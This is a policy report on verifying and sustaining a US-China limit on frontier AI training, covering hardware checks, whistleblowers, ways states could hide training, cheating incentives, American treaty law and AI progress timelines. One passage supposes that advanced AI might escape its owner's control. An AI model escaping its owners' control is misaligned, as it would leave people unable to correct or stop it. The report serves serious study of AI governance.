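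A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on their secret data without seeing each other's data. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot to test an AI system with Anthropic. Both partners were willing, though, and a government set on cheating would have far more time and money to attack the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judged that neither meters built into chips nor cryptographic proof of what a company had trained yet existed at "governance grade".

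Separate devices would avoid some of these problems, because both countries could design and examine them together and fit them to existing chips. A network tap copies a sample of the data passing between chips, while a power sensor shows how hard the chips are working. Taps may miss traffic inside a server unless manufacturers redesign the equipment around the chips, and they are useless if the data are encrypted and nobody shares the key. Power readings are imprecise, so a small forbidden project could go undetected within the margin of error. The devices could also be used for spying, so both sides would want to take some apart.

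Inspectors could then re-run samples of the declared work. A developer would hand over its training code, its data and saved copies of the model from different stages. Inspectors would repeat randomly chosen stretches of the training on trusted computers and check whether the results were nearly the same. If a company had faked 1 percent of the stretches, and re-running always exposed a fake, checking 100 stretches would catch at least one fake 63 percent of the time, and checking 300 would do so 95 percent of the time.

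Re-running does not reveal work the company never declared, so inspectors would need the power readings as well. If the declared work accounted for only 80 percent of what the chips had done, the company would have to explain the rest. A company might also produce a false training history that passes the test, and researchers don't yet have a complete defence against this.

To protect secrets, the re-running could happen in a small data centre that both governments secured. The inspecting side would supply and guard the computers so it could trust the result. The inspected side would control the room and everything leaving it, and might let out only "pass" or "fail". No such centre exists, but engineers have started work on the parts. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines re-running with network taps on a single rack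 of Nvidia H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, is running a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks.

Amodo builds this hardware, so it has an interest in the field's success, and its article reports no results. Still, the technology most needs independent attempts to break it, which *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) listed among the remaining work. Lucid's test team has the right to publish failures as well as successes, and its findings should be much better evidence than another design on paper.

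If inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the owner can turn the chips off, and it is comparatively easy to check that they are off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the last resort that makes control of known sites reliable. A total halt would therefore be easier to verify than a ban on only large training runs, but it would also cut off the hospitals, businesses and individuals that use AI services running on the same chips.

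### People who know

Large AI projects need many people, some of whom may reveal violations. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google named 1,254 for its Gemini models. Those figures probably leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. An agreement could give such employees a protected way to report violations and require some of them to attend interviews. It could also let each country's intelligence agencies keep gathering information as they do now.

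Baker and colleagues propose regular in-person meetings for whistleblowers, so that an employer cannot cut off contact. Employees could read what their company had declared about their work, on a screen that neither government's officials could see, and say whether it was true. Narrow, agreed questions would protect trade secrets. Rewards would go only to people whose claims investigators had confirmed by other means, to discourage false accusations.

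These methods need little new technology and could start sooner than methods that need special hardware. They would miss a project run by a small, loyal and closely watched group, and such groups may become more common as AI does more of the engineering. A Chinese engineer who told foreigners about a secret state project would normally risk prosecution for espionage, and a promise of protection from Beijing might not reassure anyone. Americans working on classified projects would face a similar risk. Both countries would have to change their laws before many people came forward.

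Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's consent, but they may be unwilling to reveal what they know. If an American president accused China of cheating based on a secret source, proving the accusation might expose the source.

### How a limit on compute weakens

In the example, all 100,000 chips were in one place. A cheat could divide them among ten sites of 10,000, which satellites would still have a fair chance of finding, or among 100 sites of 1,000, whose cooling equipment would not look unusual on a commercial building. Sending data between sites slows training, but engineers are reducing the slowdown. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assumes, to be cautious, that it will become minimal. Using 100 sites would increase the risk of exposure, because they need more builders, suppliers and technicians, any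 of whom might report the cheat. Chip counting would still work, because the total number of missing chips would be the same.

Better algorithms are a more serious problem. Suppose, for illustration, that every year developers halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. After two years, a model as capable as the one in the example would need 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A company could train it on 25,000 chips in the same 145 days, or on 100,000 chips in 36 days. A fixed ceiling of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would by then permit a much more capable model than the negotiators had in mind.

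The governments could keep lowering the ceiling, but they would then have to find ever smaller sites. Baker and colleagues doubt that any such limit could last indefinitely. They think governments could instead use verification to monitor the most advanced models, understand new dangers and prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap to develop. The draft treaty also tries to slow the decline in the computing power needed by restricting research into better algorithms. Those restrictions would be much harder to check than a limit on chips, because a researcher can develop an idea with very little computing power.

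A company might also avoid the ceiling by splitting its training into smaller runs. Fifty runs of 10²⁵ FLOP use as much computing power as one run of 5 × 10²⁶, yet each would be legal under a ceiling of 10²⁶. Splitting helps only if the runs can build on each other, as they can in much of modern training. For example, a developer can take a finished model, have it produce practice problems and solutions, and train it again on the best of them.

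A ceiling would therefore have to cover all the computing power used to train a model and its predecessors. The draft treaty sets a separate, lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model. Inspectors would need each model's full history, including the computing power used to make its training data. The distinction between training a model and using it, which some simpler checks depend on, would matter less and less.

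### When cheating pays

No combination of these methods would catch every violation, and it doesn't have to. It only has to make cheating a bad bet.

Suppose a government gains G if it cheats undetected and loses L if the other side catches it, both compared with keeping its promise. If the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth (1 − p) × G − p × L on average. Cheating therefore leaves the government worse off on average only when p is greater than G/(G + L).

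If a government would gain as much from cheating undetected as it would lose from being caught, the chance of detection must exceed 50 percent to deter cheating. If the gain is three times the loss, the chance must exceed 75 percent. A leader who believes that whoever wins the AI race wins everything will expect a very large gain, and may cheat even when detection is likely. A leader who thinks advanced AI might escape its owner's control will expect a smaller gain, since secretly building such a system would endanger the builder too. How much verification the two governments need therefore depends partly on how dangerous they think advanced AI is.

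Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. If each had a 30 percent chance of catching a violation and they worked independently, two would catch it 51 percent of the time and four 76 percent. Those rates would be just enough in each of the two cases above. But real checks may fail together. A security service that frightened employees into silence would probably defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

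A side that cheats will also choose the easiest way to avoid detection. If inspectors had a 95 percent chance of catching a forbidden run in a declared data centre and a 40 percent chance of finding an undeclared one, a sensible cheat would build the undeclared one, and the chance of catching it would be 40 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten found that proposals for AI agreements have focused more on monitoring known sites than on finding hidden ones.

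Shorter training runs are also harder to detect. If inspectors had a 20 percent chance of discovering a secret run each month, they would catch a four-month run about 59 percent of the time. If better algorithms cut the run to one month, their chance would fall to 20 percent.

L, the loss to a country caught cheating, depends on what happens after detection. In Dodge and Hochberg's example of Germany and the Versailles Treaty, L was close to zero, so under the formula no chance of detection would have been high enough to deter cheating. Under the phased chip deal, Washington could stop the next shipment. Under equal limits, the obvious penalty would be to abandon the agreement and resume racing, which would also hurt the country that had complied if the danger were real.

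Much of the evidence would be ambiguous. A power reading may not match the declared work, or a former employee may have a grudge. Baker and colleagues suggest a permanent commission of experts to sort out misunderstandings, followed if necessary by closer inspections, a temporary shutdown of the suspect chips and partial penalties. Without such steps, a president who received a doubtful report could only ignore it or withdraw from the agreement.

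### Is there an equivalent of naval tonnage?

The main proposals for limiting AI would count computing power, which *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls a "quantifiable and verifiable metric". The paper proposes limiting computing power only for military systems, because limits on general-purpose models remain contentious. The R Street Institute said that AI has no equivalent of the tonnage that negotiators used to limit battleships in 1922. It correctly argued that counting a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, is a poor guide to what the model can do, but the main proposals do not rely on that count.

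Computing power is the best thing to monitor because the other ingredients of AI are harder to count. Data and algorithms take up almost no space, and electricity and water have many other uses, whereas advanced AI chips are bulky in large numbers and have few other uses. Inspectors could count them much as they once measured ships, and could eventually estimate how much training the chips had done.

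Tonnage was also an imperfect measure. In the 1930s Japan declared its Mogami-class cruisers at 8,500 tons, well below their true weight, and the naval treaties had no inspectors. A chip agreement with inspectors could be harder to cheat on than those treaties, which R Street presents as easier to verify.

R Street's objection is stronger if it is about what the number means. A 35,000-ton battleship posed roughly the same threat from one year to the next, but the same amount of computing power produces a more capable model every year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, openly treats computing power as a stand-in. They would prefer to allow a model only if its developer could show that it was safe, but they think the science of AI safety is too immature for that. Negotiators would have to revise the number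 regularly, and each revision would reopen the argument over who gained from it.

R Street also said that nobody could tell a research programme that obeys a treaty from one that breaks it. The methods described here could eventually make it possible to tell the difference for large training runs, but R Street's claim still largely holds for research that needs only a few chips and a few clever people.

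### What could be ready by January 2029

In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that governments could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort, or "within a few years", as they put it elsewhere in their report. Their estimate allows for training spread across many sites and for rapid progress in algorithms, but it depends on a government paying for the work. They thought AI in weapons would remain very hard to verify even after five years.

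A serious programme would therefore take an estimated three to five years to produce the verification tools. If one started in January 2027, the tools might be ready between early 2030 and early 2032, during the next president's first term. If it started only when that president took office in January 2029, the tools might not be ready until January 2034, a year after the term ended.

The effort so far looks small. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading hardware approach, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for related work in 2025. In July 2026, according to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. Even after engineers prove that the sensors work, factories might have to make millions of them if every chip needs its own. One sensor per server rack would be quicker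 to install but less precise.

A president who took office with no new verification tools would have satellites, intelligence agencies and partial records of chip sales. If Beijing agreed, the president could add inspectors, interviews and whistleblower protections within the first year or two. These might be enough to verify a cap on the number of chips each country owns, or a temporary shutdown of named data centres. They would not be enough to verify a cap on training that let ordinary AI services keep running, which is the kind of limit most governments would find easiest to accept.

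A president could still sign an agreement before the verification arrangements were finished. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit the size of underground nuclear tests, but American doubts about verification helped delay ratification. In 1988 scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the treaty came into force in 1990. The sixteen-year delay was tolerable because both governments said they would observe the limit in the meantime. An AI agreement that depended on unverified promises for a similar period would be close to worthless, since the technology would have changed completely.

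*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that the US government set up a dedicated project to develop verification methods, partly through a defence contract with Nvidia. Trump could approve such a project without accepting any limit on American AI. Amodo says that engineers also need governments to decide which claims they most want to verify, because some tools can verify only one claim.

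Chinese engineers would have to take part early. Beijing is unlikely to let American devices near its chips before its own specialists have examined them, so a purely American programme could leave the next president with tools that only one side trusted. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, suggest that US national laboratories help run technical dialogues with China, and name the Cooperative Monitoring Center at Sandia, where both work. Joint trials could begin there on a few racks of older chips that contain no secrets.

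## Whether an American commitment can outlast a president

Even if Beijing accepted a limit on frontier AI that both sides could check, it could reasonably doubt that Washington would keep it after the next election. A president can make a commitment to another country in three legal forms, and successors have been able to withdraw from all of them. The form mainly affects how long withdrawal takes and what remains afterwards. Past agreements tended to last when later governments still found them useful, including one the Senate never approved.

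### Treaties, executive agreements and political commitments

| | Treaty | Executive agreement | Political commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must approve it | Two thirds of the senators voting | The president, relying on a law, an earlier treaty or the Constitution | The president or other officials |
| Binding under international law | Yes | Yes | No |
| What Congress must receive | The text, before it votes | The text and the legal authority for it, usually the month after signature | The same, if the commitment is important enough, with some exemptions |
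| How a successor can end it | By giving the notice it requires, though Congress may object | By giving the notice it requires, unless Congress has set other terms | At any time |
| Time needed to conclude it | Months at best, often one to two years | Days or weeks, longer if Congress must vote | A single meeting |

In American law, a treaty is an agreement that the president submits to the Senate. The Constitution lets the president make treaties "provided two thirds of the Senators present concur" (Justia, *The Treaty Making Power*). If all 100 senators vote, a treaty needs 67 of them, 11 more than the Democrats will have in January. Presidents mostly avoid this process. Between 1939 and 1989, the United States made 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements, according to a State Department count cited in The ALI Adviser's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments in the U.S. Foreign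 Relations Law Restatement*.

Governments can conclude treaties quickly when they are eager to. American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests in under two weeks, and it came into force less than three months after those talks began. But the three governments had been discussing a test ban since 1958.

Executive agreements have the same status as treaties under international law, according to Brookings (2020). The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023) explains that most of them rest on laws in which Congress authorised the president to make agreements of a certain kind. Congress can also approve an agreement after the president has signed it, as it did by joint resolution in 1972 for the first US-Soviet limits on offensive nuclear missiles. A president in 2029 might find this route attractive because, even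 if opponents in the Senate insisted on 60 votes to end debate, the coming Senate's numbers mean the Democrats would need only four Republicans, instead of the 11 needed for a treaty.

The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972, which Congress strengthened in 2022, requires the secretary of state to send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees the text of new agreements each month, along with the legal authority claimed for them. (The Act appears in the U.S. Code as *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions*.) The public normally gets the same material within 120 days after an agreement takes effect. The secretary must also tell Congress about any new law needed to carry the agreement out. If a president promised China that American companies would test their models before release, the secretary would probably have to report that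 Congress had not yet made testing compulsory.

A political commitment needs no vote, even on war and peace. In June 2026 Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum to end what *Ceasefire Without End* (Stuster, 2026) describes as a 110-day war. Pakistan's prime minister also signed it, according to NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026). The White House sent Congress the text the next day (Arab News, *White House sends text of interim US-Iran agreement to US Congress*, 2026). Yet the State Department lists the memorandum as a non-binding instrument.

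According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the administration must send Congress the text of a non-binding commitment if it could significantly affect foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee or the House Foreign Affairs Committee asks for it in writing. The senior Democrat on the Senate committee used this power in 2025 to obtain the text of an arrangement with El Salvador about detainees.

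But the rule exempts anything concluded under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. The duty to write down oral agreements also seems to apply only to binding ones. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI concerns the armed forces and is known publicly from Bessent's account, so it could fall outside the law on both grounds. The next president might then have no official text of what Trump promised.

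Compliance with the Act is uneven. In June 2026 Congress's auditors made seven recommendations to the State Department, including that it report more promptly and completely. On 31 August a federal court let the publisher of Lawfare proceed with a lawsuit over late and missing texts. But under the department's regulations, reproduced by CustomsMobile, a breach of the reporting rules does not affect an agreement's validity, so a late report would not release either country from its promise.

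The president usually chooses the form of a commitment with the State Department's advice, but an arms control law restricts the choice. U.S. Code's *Policy formulation* (2021) bars any action, under any statute, that would oblige the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner", except by treaty or with new legislation. Exchanging incident warnings or test methods would fall well outside this restriction, but a ceiling on training runs might fall within it if it covered secret military projects. A president could try to avoid the law by calling the ceiling a political commitment, which creates no legal obligation, but Beijing would then have reason to question how seriously to take it.

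Congress could also demand to review any AI deal. In 2015, it passed a law requiring President Barack Obama to submit any nuclear agreement with Iran, binding or not, for congressional review.

### How a successor can leave

A new president can abandon a political commitment on the first day. In July 2015, the Obama administration concluded the nuclear deal with Iran and five other powers, including China. The deal limited Iran's nuclear work in return for sanctions relief. The Congressional Research Service (2018) noted that both the Obama and Trump administrations treated it as non-binding, so Trump could leave without anyone's consent.

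Leaving the Iran nuclear deal was also easy in practice. Obama had lifted some sanctions by executive order, which a successor could reverse with another order. He had suspended others with waivers lasting from 120 days to a year. Days before Trump left the deal in May 2018, the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* explained that he could restore those sanctions by letting the waivers expire. The UN Security Council had endorsed the deal unanimously, and lawyers disagreed about whether this made parts of it binding. Beijing could not count on a similar endorsement to keep the United States in an agreement limiting AI.

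Binding agreements usually require notice before a country withdraws. If the text allows withdrawal but sets no notice period, international law requires 12 months' notice. Obama joined the Paris climate agreement by executive agreement, and its terms delayed the first American exit by more than three years, from Trump's announcement in June 2017 until November 2020. Biden rejoined in February 2021, and Trump withdrew again in January 2026. The notice periods gave other governments time to adjust, but American policy still reversed three times in under ten years.

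Senate approval gives a treaty limited protection, because the Constitution has no rule for how treaties end. In December 1978 President Jimmy Carter announced that he would terminate the US defence treaty with Taiwan as part of recognising the government in Beijing. Members of Congress sued him and won in a district court, but an appeals court ruled for Carter. The Supreme Court then ordered the case dismissed without deciding whether he could end the treaty on his own. Carter's decision benefited Beijing, but a later president could use the same power to leave a treaty with China.

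In *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements*, the legal scholar Harold Koh lists ten arrangements that the first Trump administration announced it was leaving, including Senate-approved treaties and the Iran deal. Koh thinks Congress should take part even in withdrawals from political agreements, but courts have not required this.

Congress has tried to stop presidents from leaving one treaty, the North Atlantic Treaty, on their own. A December 2023 law forbids the president to withdraw from NATO without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an Act of Congress. It also bars spending on a withdrawal and requires 180 days' notice to the foreign affairs committees. *Leaving the Twilight Zone* argues that Congress has the power to do this, but the Supreme Court has never settled the question.

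The Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another, is a discouraging precedent. In 2019 Congress required the president to warn it 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal. Trump gave notice in May 2020 without that warning, and government lawyers called the requirement unconstitutional. A similar requirement for an AI treaty might slow a president who wanted to leave, but China could not rely on it.

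A treaty can also be harder to restore than an executive agreement. Biden needed only 30 days to rejoin the Paris agreement, because he could do it alone. Rejoining Open Skies might have required another two-thirds vote in the Senate, though Biden cited Russian violations when he decided against it. A president who expects power to alternate between the parties might choose an executive agreement for AI so that a later, sympathetic president could restore it quickly.

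### Presidents who inherited an agreement or a negotiation

The times in this table run from the new president's inauguration.

| Case | What the president inherited | Form | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II, 1977–79 | Unfinished talks with an agreed outline | Treaty | Signature after 29 months, but no Senate vote |
| North Korea, 2001–02 | A working agreement that was behind schedule | Political commitment | Collapse within two years |
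| New START, 2009–11 | A treaty due to expire that year | Treaty | Signature after 15 months, in force after 24 |
| New START extension, 2021 | A treaty due to expire in 16 days | Executive agreement | In force after 14 days |
| Iran, 2021–22 | A deal the United States had left | Political commitment | No agreement after about 20 months |

The extension of New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, was by far the quickest. Biden offered it on 21 January 2021, his first full day in office, according to Common Dreams (2021). The U.S. State Department's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2021) records an exchange of diplomatic notes in Moscow on 26 January, and the extension took effect on 3 February. The Senate did not have to vote because the treaty it had approved in 2010 already allowed one extension of up to five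 years.

Negotiating New START had taken much longer. Its predecessor, START, was due to expire on 5 December 2009, and George W. Bush's administration had left the replacement to the next president. The U.S. Department of Defense dates the negotiations from 1 April 2009, when Obama met the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, in London. Formal talks began in Rome on 24 April, and in July the presidents agreed on a range for each main limit. They signed the treaty on 8 April 2010, four months after START expired.

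The Senate held more than 20 hearings before approving the treaty by 71 votes to 26 on 22 December, according to *The New START Treaty* (Woolf, 2016). The treaty took effect in February 2011, 22 months after the London meeting. Conditions were favourable, because both presidents wanted the treaty and their officials had 15 years of experience inspecting each other's forces under START. Negotiators on AI would start without agreed definitions or trained inspectors.

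SALT II was meant to limit American and Soviet nuclear missiles and bombers. Negotiations began under Richard Nixon, and Gerald Ford agreed on an outline with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in November 1974. Jimmy Carter took office in January 1977 and proposed deeper cuts two months later. The Soviets rejected them at once, and the two sides returned to something closer to Ford's outline. Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty on 18 June 1979. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on the treaty, and the Senate never voted on it.

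Ronald Reagan had campaigned against SALT II and called it "fatally flawed", but in 1982 he said he would not undercut its limits as long as the Soviets showed equal restraint. His administration accused the Soviets of violations, but the United States did not deliberately exceed the limits until November 1986. By then the unratified treaty had influenced both countries' forces for more than seven years, partly because American military planners thought the Soviets could add weapons faster without the limits.

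### Extending a live agreement and rebuilding a broken one

The Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994 was a political commitment between the United States and North Korea. North Korea promised to freeze its plutonium programme, and the United States promised to supply heavy fuel oil every year and to arrange for two nuclear reactors less suited to making weapons. The freeze was still in place when George W. Bush took office in January 2001. His secretary of state, Colin Powell, said the new administration would pick up where Bill Clinton had left off. But the next day Bush said publicly that he distrusted North Korea, and he then ordered a policy review.

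In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of having a secret programme to enrich uranium. The fuel shipments stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, and in January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. New talks among six countries began in August 2003, and were still going on when North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. The change of president was only one cause of the collapse, since North Korea had probably begun its uranium work in the late 1990s.

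The Iran nuclear deal shows how hard it can be to restore an agreement even when both governments say they want to. Trump left the deal in May 2018. Iran stayed within its limits for another year, then began to exceed them. Biden had promised to rejoin if Iran returned to compliance. Indirect talks opened in Vienna in April 2021, stopped in June when Iran elected a new president, and resumed in late November. Diplomats came close to a deal in March 2022, and the European Union circulated what it called a final text in August, but the talks had stalled by September.

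One obstacle was Iran's demand for a guarantee that no later American president would leave again, which Biden had no legal means of providing. Events since 2018 had created others. Iran had built better centrifuges and gained experience that it could not give back, and it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, against the deal's limit of 3.67 percent. Trump had added sanctions that Iran wanted removed but Biden found politically difficult to lift. Dawn's *The ‘Islamabad MoU’ raising hopes for peace in Mideast* (2026) reported that the June 2026 memorandum left Iran's nuclear programme to a further 60 days of talks.

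An extension preserves a text that both sides have already accepted, along with the officials and routines that support it. Negotiators who rebuild a broken agreement must also decide how to treat what each side did after it broke. This could be very difficult with AI. Suppose the two countries held to a training limit until 2030 and then abandoned it for two years. By 2032, each might have models trained well above the old limit, and copies could exist in places no inspector had seen, so neither government could return to the situation the old text described.

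But extending an agreement does not ensure that a new one will follow. Biden's officials hoped the New START extension would allow time for talks on new arrangements, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Extend New START for Five Years*. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year into the war in Ukraine, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the treaty's caps, according to PBS's *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty*.

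Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that New START expired on 5 February 2026 without an American reply to Russia's offer to keep observing its limits informally. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that Trump had told a reporter the offer sounded "like a good idea". It adds that budget cuts at the State Department, the nuclear security agency and the intelligence director's office have reduced the government's ability to carry out a new agreement. The next president may need many of the same kinds of specialists to negotiate on AI.

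### The US-China record

China has repeatedly suspended official talks with the United States in the middle of a president's term. Beijing suspended maritime safety talks after Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, 19 months into Biden's term. They did not resume until April 2024, five months after Biden and Xi met at Woodside. In July 2024 China suspended new talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. The two governments had held only one round, the previous November.

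The maritime talks continued after Trump succeeded Biden in January 2025, while the AI talks lapsed. The two militaries have met twice a year since April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, which relays a South China Morning Post report. Global Times reports that officers met in Hawaii in May 2026, before the Shanghai talks in November.

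A likely reason for the difference is that the maritime talks have a signed agreement from 1998, an annual meeting and military officers who stay in their jobs when presidents change. The Geneva meeting on AI had none of these. The 1998 agreement did not prevent the break in 2022, but both sides could return to it when relations improved. The US-China agreement on science and technology, which Carter signed in 1979, has a similar history. Successive administrations renewed it through seven changes of president. It lapsed for a few months in 2024 before the two governments renewed it in a narrower form for five years.

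All these arrangements concern discussion or cooperation, and none limits what either country may build. They are good evidence that a well-organised SI Dialogue could outlast Trump, but weak evidence that a limit on AI development could.

### What makes a commitment last

Benefits that arrive in stages give both governments a reason to continue, if they arrive on time. Yearly fuel deliveries to North Korea helped keep the plutonium freeze in place for eight years. The larger benefit, two reactors planned for 2003, fell far behind schedule, and workers poured the first concrete only in August 2002. By then North Korea could reasonably doubt that it would ever receive the reactors.

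Phased chip relief would have a related weakness, because a new president could stop the shipments even if China had not cheated, and Chinese companies would plan for that. Many Western banks stayed out of Iran even while the nuclear deal was in force, partly because they feared that sanctions would return, so Iran received less than its negotiators had expected. The French oil company Total signed a large gas contract there in 2017 and left the following year after Trump restored sanctions. An American promise of chips in 2029 could likewise lose much of its value to China even while the United States was keeping it.

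Domestic law is more durable than a president's orders. The Congressional Research Service concluded in a 2018 study of withdrawal from international agreements that a president who leaves an agreement probably cannot cancel the laws Congress passed to carry it out, because repealing a law takes another law. If Congress required American companies to test frontier models before release, that requirement would survive the end of a parallel agreement with China. A president who opposed the requirement could still enforce it weakly or appoint officials who did not believe in it.

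Biden's AI policies had no such protection because he had set most of them by executive order and regulation. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on the day he returned to office. Werbach notes that the Trump administration also rescinded Biden's rule on worldwide chip distribution and narrowed federal AI safety work to cybersecurity and alignment (whether systems act as their developers intend). Werbach says those two subjects survived because officials recognised that failures there could damage national security. A future deal might last longer if it focused on dangers that both administrations took seriously.

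Support in both parties makes it less likely that the next president will have campaigned against the agreement. New START had 13 Republican votes in the Senate. The Iran deal had none, and in September 2015, 58 senators voted to advance a resolution rejecting it, two short of the number needed. Many Republicans also disliked the Agreed Framework from the start, and their party won control of Congress 18 days after it was signed. But bipartisan support does not last forever. Trump let New START expire 15 years after the Senate approved it by a wide margin.

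A president will also hesitate to leave an agreement if the other side can retaliate immediately. Reagan had to consider how many weapons the Soviets would add without SALT II. Leaving the Iran deal was easier for Trump because Iran's first breaches came a year later, and his successor had to deal with most of the consequences. Under an AI agreement, China might withhold the weights of models that failed a biological weapons test, but be free to publish them if the United States withdrew. That would give an American president a concrete reason to stay, though the threat would be ugly and would endanger China as well.

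Some of these protections conflict, because making it harder for the United States to leave the agreement also makes it harder to suspend it in response to Chinese cheating. Negotiators could reduce the problem by allowing a country to act immediately after a proven violation, but requiring a year's notice from a country that had merely changed its mind. They would still have to agree on who decides what counts as proof.

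### How far these cases apply to AI

The five cases in the table are all famous and all concern nuclear technology, so they cannot give a success rate for presidents who reopen talks with a rival. In most of them, something else happened at the same time, such as the invasion of Afghanistan or the discovery of a secret programme. The cases are more useful for identifying what can go wrong.

The largest difference from nuclear arms control is that private companies own frontier AI systems. Obama could order the armed forces to remove the deployed warheads he had promised to cut, but a president negotiating over AI can promise only what the law allows the government to require of the companies or what they agree to do voluntarily. A voluntary promise may not survive a change in the companies' leadership or finances, even if the president stays the same.

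Private ownership of AI companies could occasionally help a commitment outlast a president. After Trump announced the first withdrawal from the Paris agreement, hundreds of American companies and several states publicly pledged to keep pursuing its goals. AI companies might likewise keep testing models by an agreed method after a new president left the agreement, if they had done so for several years and their customers had come to expect the results. A limit on training would be much less likely to survive this way, because the first company to ignore it could gain a large advantage.

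AI restraint is also easier to undo than missile cuts. When the United States left the 1987 treaty, the missiles that the two superpowers had destroyed under it were still gone. A company that had paused a training run could restart it within days of a president's decision, as long as it had kept its chips and data. Notice periods would therefore matter more for AI than for missiles. A year of continued inspections after one side announced its departure would give the other time to prepare.

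New START kept the same central limits for 15 years, but an AI agreement would need frequent changes as developers learned to do more with the same computing power. A president could not ask two thirds of the Senate to approve each change. Congress could instead pass a law that set the purpose of the limit, made it binding on American companies and allowed the president to change it with China within a stated range. New START had a joint commission that met at least twice a year to settle compliance questions, and a similar body could prepare the changes. A successor could still leave the agreement with China, but would need Congress to repeal the limit on American companies.

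## What waiting until January 2029 would change

On 4 December 2026, the next president's inauguration was 778 days away. A signed limit on frontier AI would be further off, because presidents have usually needed more than a year in office to conclude an arms control agreement with a rival. How much that delay matters depends on how fast AI advances and whether Chinese companies catch up in the meantime.

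### The calendar

Trump and Xi have one more meeting planned this year, at the G20 summit in Miami. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported that Washington had cut down the G20's formal agenda and saw the summit mainly as a setting for the two leaders to meet. The trade truce expires a few weeks after the summit. If the truce collapsed, the AI dialogue might collapse too, since the same economic officials have handled both.

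| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-December 2026 | G20 summit in Miami |
| January 2027 | New Congress meets, and the trade truce expires on the 10th |
| Autumn 2027 | Chinese Communist Party congress |
| Early 2028 | Taiwan's presidential election and the first US primaries |
| 7 November 2028 | US presidential election |
| 20 January 2029 | Inauguration |
| Late April to June 2029 | Likely end of a policy review |

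The winner of the 2028 election will have 74 days before the inauguration to choose a team, and many senior appointees will then need Senate confirmation. Obama's chief negotiator for New START, Rose Gottemoeller, took office in early April 2009 and opened formal talks with the Russians the same month. But the Senate did not confirm Biden's ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, until December 2021, almost 11 months into the term.

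New presidents also tend to review policy before they negotiate. George W. Bush's review of North Korea policy lasted until June 2001, and Biden's until the end of April 2021. A president who did the same in 2029 would probably have proposals ready for Beijing between late April and June.

Past arms control negotiations give a rough idea of how long an agreement might take. Obama signed New START 15 months after his inauguration, and Carter signed SALT II after 29 months. Both periods include time for appointments and reviews. The next president would sign an agreement in April 2030 at Obama's pace, or in June 2031 at Carter's.

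The April 2030 date is optimistic because Obama's negotiators could build on an earlier treaty. If the AI dialogue had lapsed by 2029, officials might first spend the one to two years that the Asia Society study allows for building technical and political channels. At Carter's pace, a two-year delay would push an agreement to June 2033, after the president's first term ends.

A smaller package could come sooner. If the two governments wanted only incident warnings and shared test methods, they could write these into a political commitment, which needs no vote. The leaders could announce it around the end of 2029, after six months of bargaining following the policy review.

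### How far AI could advance in the meantime

METR, a US non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 could handle tasks of about three and a half minutes in 2023, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could handle tasks of about 12 hours in February 2026.

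If the length doubles at a steady rate, it grows over the 778 days by a factor of 2 raised to the power of 778 divided by the doubling time in days:

- doubling every four months (about 122 days): 2^6.39, or about 84 times
- doubling every 196 days: 2^3.97, or about 16 times

Several recent estimates support the faster rate. McGuire cites two studies that found a doubling about every four months since 2024, and the UK AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months using a stricter version of METR's measure, in which the model must succeed 80 percent of the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives the slower rate, which covers the whole period since 2019. It also gave an even shorter doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, but METR later corrected its method, which lowered the results for recent models by up to 20 percent.

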